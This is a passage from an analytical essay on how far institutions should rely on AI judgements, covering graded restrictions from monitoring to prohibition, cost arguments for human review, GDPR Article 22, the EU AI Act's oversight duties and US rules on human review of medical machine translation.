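The organisation that pays for review often isn't the one that suffers from the errors. If lawsuits and lost business cost a hospital only $1,000 for each $10,000 of harm to patients, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves the hospital $10 per case and costs it $20. The hospital will skip the review, even though it would prevent $100 of harm to patients per case. This is a good reason for the law to require some reviews, whether or not machines understand what they are judging.

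### From monitoring to prohibition

Review is one of several possible restrictions. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Restriction | How it works | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Outputs go straight into use, and staff check a sample | A low error rate in the same setting, and errors that staff can still put right |
| Abstention | The system passes doubtful cases to a person | Confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers on local cases |
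| Human review | A person approves every output before anyone acts on it | Errors too costly to leave to sampling, and reviewers who demonstrably catch them |
| Advice only | A person makes the decision and treats the output as one input | People who do better with the advice than without it, or a choice that depends on more than the prediction |
| Prohibition | Nobody may use the system for this purpose | A tool that does not measure what it is supposed to, or grave errors that nobody can catch and a better alternative |

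The order is only rough, because a judge who always follows an "advisory" score gives an AI more power than a translator who carefully corrects its drafts.

One detailed proposal for AI medical translation bases the restrictions on how much evidence there is that a system works. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a February 2026 paper by Chukwuebuka Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford. They would let hospitals rely mainly on continuous monitoring where a system's performance is already well documented, as with GPT-4o in Spanish. Independent bodies would have to test a system before it was used for new or high-risk purposes, or for languages with little digital text. The test would measure whether patients understand what to do after reading the translation, and the AI translation would have to do no worse than a certified human one.

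Patient comprehension is a better measure than linguistic accuracy, since an accurate page can still be too difficult to follow. But "no worse" is expensive to prove. Suppose 80% of patients understand a professional translation, and researchers want to rule out the machine version being more than five percentage points worse. With the usual statistical standards, they need about

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

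patients in each group. Few hospitals see 2,000 patients who read Tigrinya. The Stanford group wants a public register of such studies, so that small hospitals can use results from elsewhere. That would help, although results from one hospital do not automatically apply to another.

Prohibition is easiest to defend when no amount of testing could justify a use of AI, as with some researchers' attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The EU's AI Act already bans a related use, predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime.

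### The case for keeping language models out

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), would keep these systems out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) gave a practical version of the argument. She started from the claim that language models mimic language without understanding it, but most of her criteria for acceptable use don't depend on that claim. She requires that either only the form of the text matters or somebody can check its content thoroughly and efficiently, and that fluent wording doesn't mislead anyone. Somebody must also have tested the software for the particular use, in a version that won't change behind the scenes, and a person or organisation must be accountable for the text.

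Bender then considered whether users of various tools could verify the output, correct for bias and find the time to do so. For health workers, machine translation failed all three tests. Drafting discharge summaries passed the first two, but she was unsure whether users would have the time. For patients, diagnostic assistants and "robo-therapists" failed, but a language interface to a database of vetted information passed. She concluded that vetting takes so much time and expertise that language model output is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting".

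This argument has held up better than its examples. Models make far fewer errors than in 2023, but a doctor who can't read Chinese still can't check a Chinese translation. The requirement for a stable version also matters more now that hospitals often use models over the internet. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital will have measured the error rate of a model it no longer uses.

However, the same use can pass or fail depending on who reviews the output. Professional translators can check a machine draft, and did so quickly in the study of GPT-4o's discharge instructions. Bender's cross against machine translation is therefore too pessimistic when a translator reviews the draft, though it is right when a doctor does.

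The main disagreement is over whether checking is always necessary. Bender requires it whenever content matters. Under the decision rule, checking is worthwhile only when errors are common or serious enough. Someone can agree with Bender that the system understands nothing but disagree with her about checking, because they think a patient with no interpreter is better off with an unchecked translation than with nothing.

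### Showing validity for each use

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who wants to use a predictive model in high-stakes decisions must justify each use separately, by showing at least three things. The model must be valid, meaning that it predicts what people think it predicts, with acceptable accuracy in the real setting. It must fit the values of the people it affects. It must also be reliable, meaning that its results stay stable over time and across users.

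Coston and colleagues criticise ethics checklists on which a team confirms that it has completed every step before release. Such lists are designed on the assumption that the team will release the model, which encourages the team to brush concerns aside. They would first ask whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all.

Their main example is child welfare screening, in which hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They suggest that developers begin by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. Here the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The developers then compare this with what the records contain:

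- Another call about the same child is on record for every family, but people may call when there has been no harm, or fail to call when there has. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk.
- Removal from home is closer to serious harm, but the records show it only for families that somebody investigated.

An investigation can also change the outcome by leading to help for the family. A model trained on these records could learn that such families are low-risk and recommend not investigating similar ones, as the pneumonia programs did with patients with asthma.

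These problems don't always rule a model out. Coston and colleagues cite research on a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores children on how likely they are to be removed from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury. Hospitals record injuries independently of the child welfare agency's decisions, so this is useful evidence that the score reflects real danger.

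This approach places the burden of proof sensibly, but it leaves open how much proof is enough. Coston and colleagues accept that no model matches its setting perfectly, and they only sketch the questions developers should answer. The hotline workers' judgement has probably never passed such a test either. A county that requires proof of validity for the model but not for the workers' judgement may end up relying on the worse of the two.

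### The cost of refusing a better predictor

Grove and Meehl, who compared formulas with clinicians, argued that it is unethical to use the less accurate of two methods for important decisions. Suppose doctors misjudge 5% of patients with a dangerous condition and a system misjudges 2%. Among 10,000 such patients, refusing to use the system means 300 extra errors. If one error in 20 is fatal, 15 more people die. Nobody can tell which patients the system would have saved, so a hospital may find these deaths easier to accept than one death that a machine visibly caused.

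The same reasoning applies to delay. If the system turns out to work, a two-year trial will have kept people from benefiting from it in the meantime. This is a serious objection to treating refusal as the safe default.

But the argument depends on the system being better in the place where people will use it. Wide adoption does not establish this, as the first Epic sepsis model showed. Hospitals can check more easily by running a system silently, so that it scores current patients while doctors treat them as usual without seeing the scores. After a few months, the hospital can compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Silent testing withholds no existing care and gives a local error rate much sooner than a full trial. Finding out whether doctors would use the scores well still requires a trial.

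The argument also works best when everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Doctors, patients and relatives nearly all want to detect sepsis. They may disagree about whether an 85-year-old should have a risky operation, and a more accurate forecast of survival won't settle the disagreement.

### Reasons that would remain with a perfect system

If an AI system understood its subject as well as the best human expert, much of the case for human review would disappear, because the purpose of review is to catch errors from missed context and new conditions. Several other reasons to restrict reliance on the system would remain.

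Accountability is one reason to restrict reliance on AI judgements. If a doctor harms a patient through carelessness, the patient can sue and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Bender objects that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. The remedy is to decide in advance who answers for the output, and to choose someone who can prevent errors. Patients are no safer if a hospital makes a nurse answerable for translations the nurse can't read.

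People may also have a right to contest a decision, even an accurate one. A defendant facing detention may want to argue that the record is wrong or that the court has overlooked something. To do so effectively, the defendant needs to know the reasons for the decision and to reach someone with the power to change it before it is too late.

Other choices depend on a patient's values. In a July 2026 Los Angeles Times article, the physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe a retired teacher whose symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The patient mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those goals better and also had good evidence behind them. Weinstein and Gurel say that about a quarter of US healthcare spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences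 matter in this way. They conclude that AI should inform such decisions but not replace them. Weinstein also works for Microsoft, which sells AI systems, so he has no obvious interest in exaggerating their limits.

Part of this problem is missing information, which a chatbot could get by asking patients what matters most to them. A surgeon who never asks makes the same mistake as the symptom checker. But even if the system or the surgeon knew the answer, the decision would still belong to the patient, so restricting the system to advice is justified here.

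### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

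In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could automate decisions needed for a contract even when a person could have made them. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position. The original article therefore still applies.

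Article 22 addresses concerns about accountability and contestability well. It is a poor tool for preventing errors, because it sets no standard of accuracy for the machine or the person who steps in. It also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Even so, the right to contest helps only people who suspect that something went wrong, and an asylum seeker whose statement was mistranslated may not know about the error.

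### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026, a few days before most of them would have taken effect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, law enforcement, migration and justice from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

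Article 14 targets the right problem, since human checks often fail because people defer to the machine. But awareness of this tendency may not be enough to prevent it, since people sometimes deferred even when they had made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, calls further research on how people work with AI essential for effective safeguards. In terms of the decision rule, Article 14 requires conditions that should raise the reviewer's catch rate, but it does not require anyone to measure that rate. A regulator could ask providers to plant known errors among real cases and report how many the reviewers find.

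The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for some police, migration and asylum uses. If each person catches half of the false matches independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%

In the earlier example, the second reviewer would save another $50 per case for $20. That calculation assumes the two reviewers' judgements are independent, but they are not when both people compare the same pair of faces, just as the Fargo detective's check was not independent of the software's match. It would be better to require that one of the checks use evidence other than appearance.

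The Act may also fail to cover translation errors where they matter most. Its introductory text lists translating initial documents as a preparatory task, and systems that only perform such tasks can fall outside the high-risk category. This is reasonable for sorting files but harder to defend for an asylum claim, where the initial document may be the applicant's own statement.

### Human review of critical translations in the US

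The third rule directly addresses machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its translation requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

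The government allows some flexibility in emergencies. In the Federal Register (2024), it gives the example of a paramedic who has no other way to talk to a patient. The paramedic may use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. When the rule doesn't require a review, the government recommends warning patients that a translation may contain errors.

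The requirement is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination that the language rules are based on. In July it stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says that change applies only to Title VI.

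This rule fits the failure it is meant to prevent better than the other two do. It requires a reviewer who can read both versions, and it targets the non-literal and technical language that led to errors like "hold the kidney medicine". It also doesn't depend on whether the software understands anything.

The evidence behind it is old, however. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the proposed version of the rule, from 2022, as stating that every study HHS had reviewed found error rates too high for use in healthcare. Those studies predate current language models. The requirement can survive a large improvement, though. Suppose a translator's check costs $10 and catches 80% of harmful errors, and 1% of pages contain one. The check pays if a harmful error costs more than

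10 / (0.8 × 0.01) = $1,250

which is less than many American emergency visits. If only one page in 10,000 contained a harmful error, the figure would be $125,000, and the case for checking every routine page would be much weaker. Error rates could reach that level in Spanish long before they do in Somali, but the rule treats all languages alike. HHS could let hospitals move to monitoring for a particular language once good studies support it, as the Stanford group proposes.

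The rule fits conversation less well than written pages. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the regulations neither clearly include nor exclude AI interpreting, although HHS stated in 2024 that its definition of machine translation covers speech. A translator can correct a discharge page before the patient goes home, but a patient hears a machine-interpreted sentence at once and may have agreed to a treatment by the time anyone reviews the recording. For conversations, a hospital can get the same protection only by having a qualified interpreter on the line.
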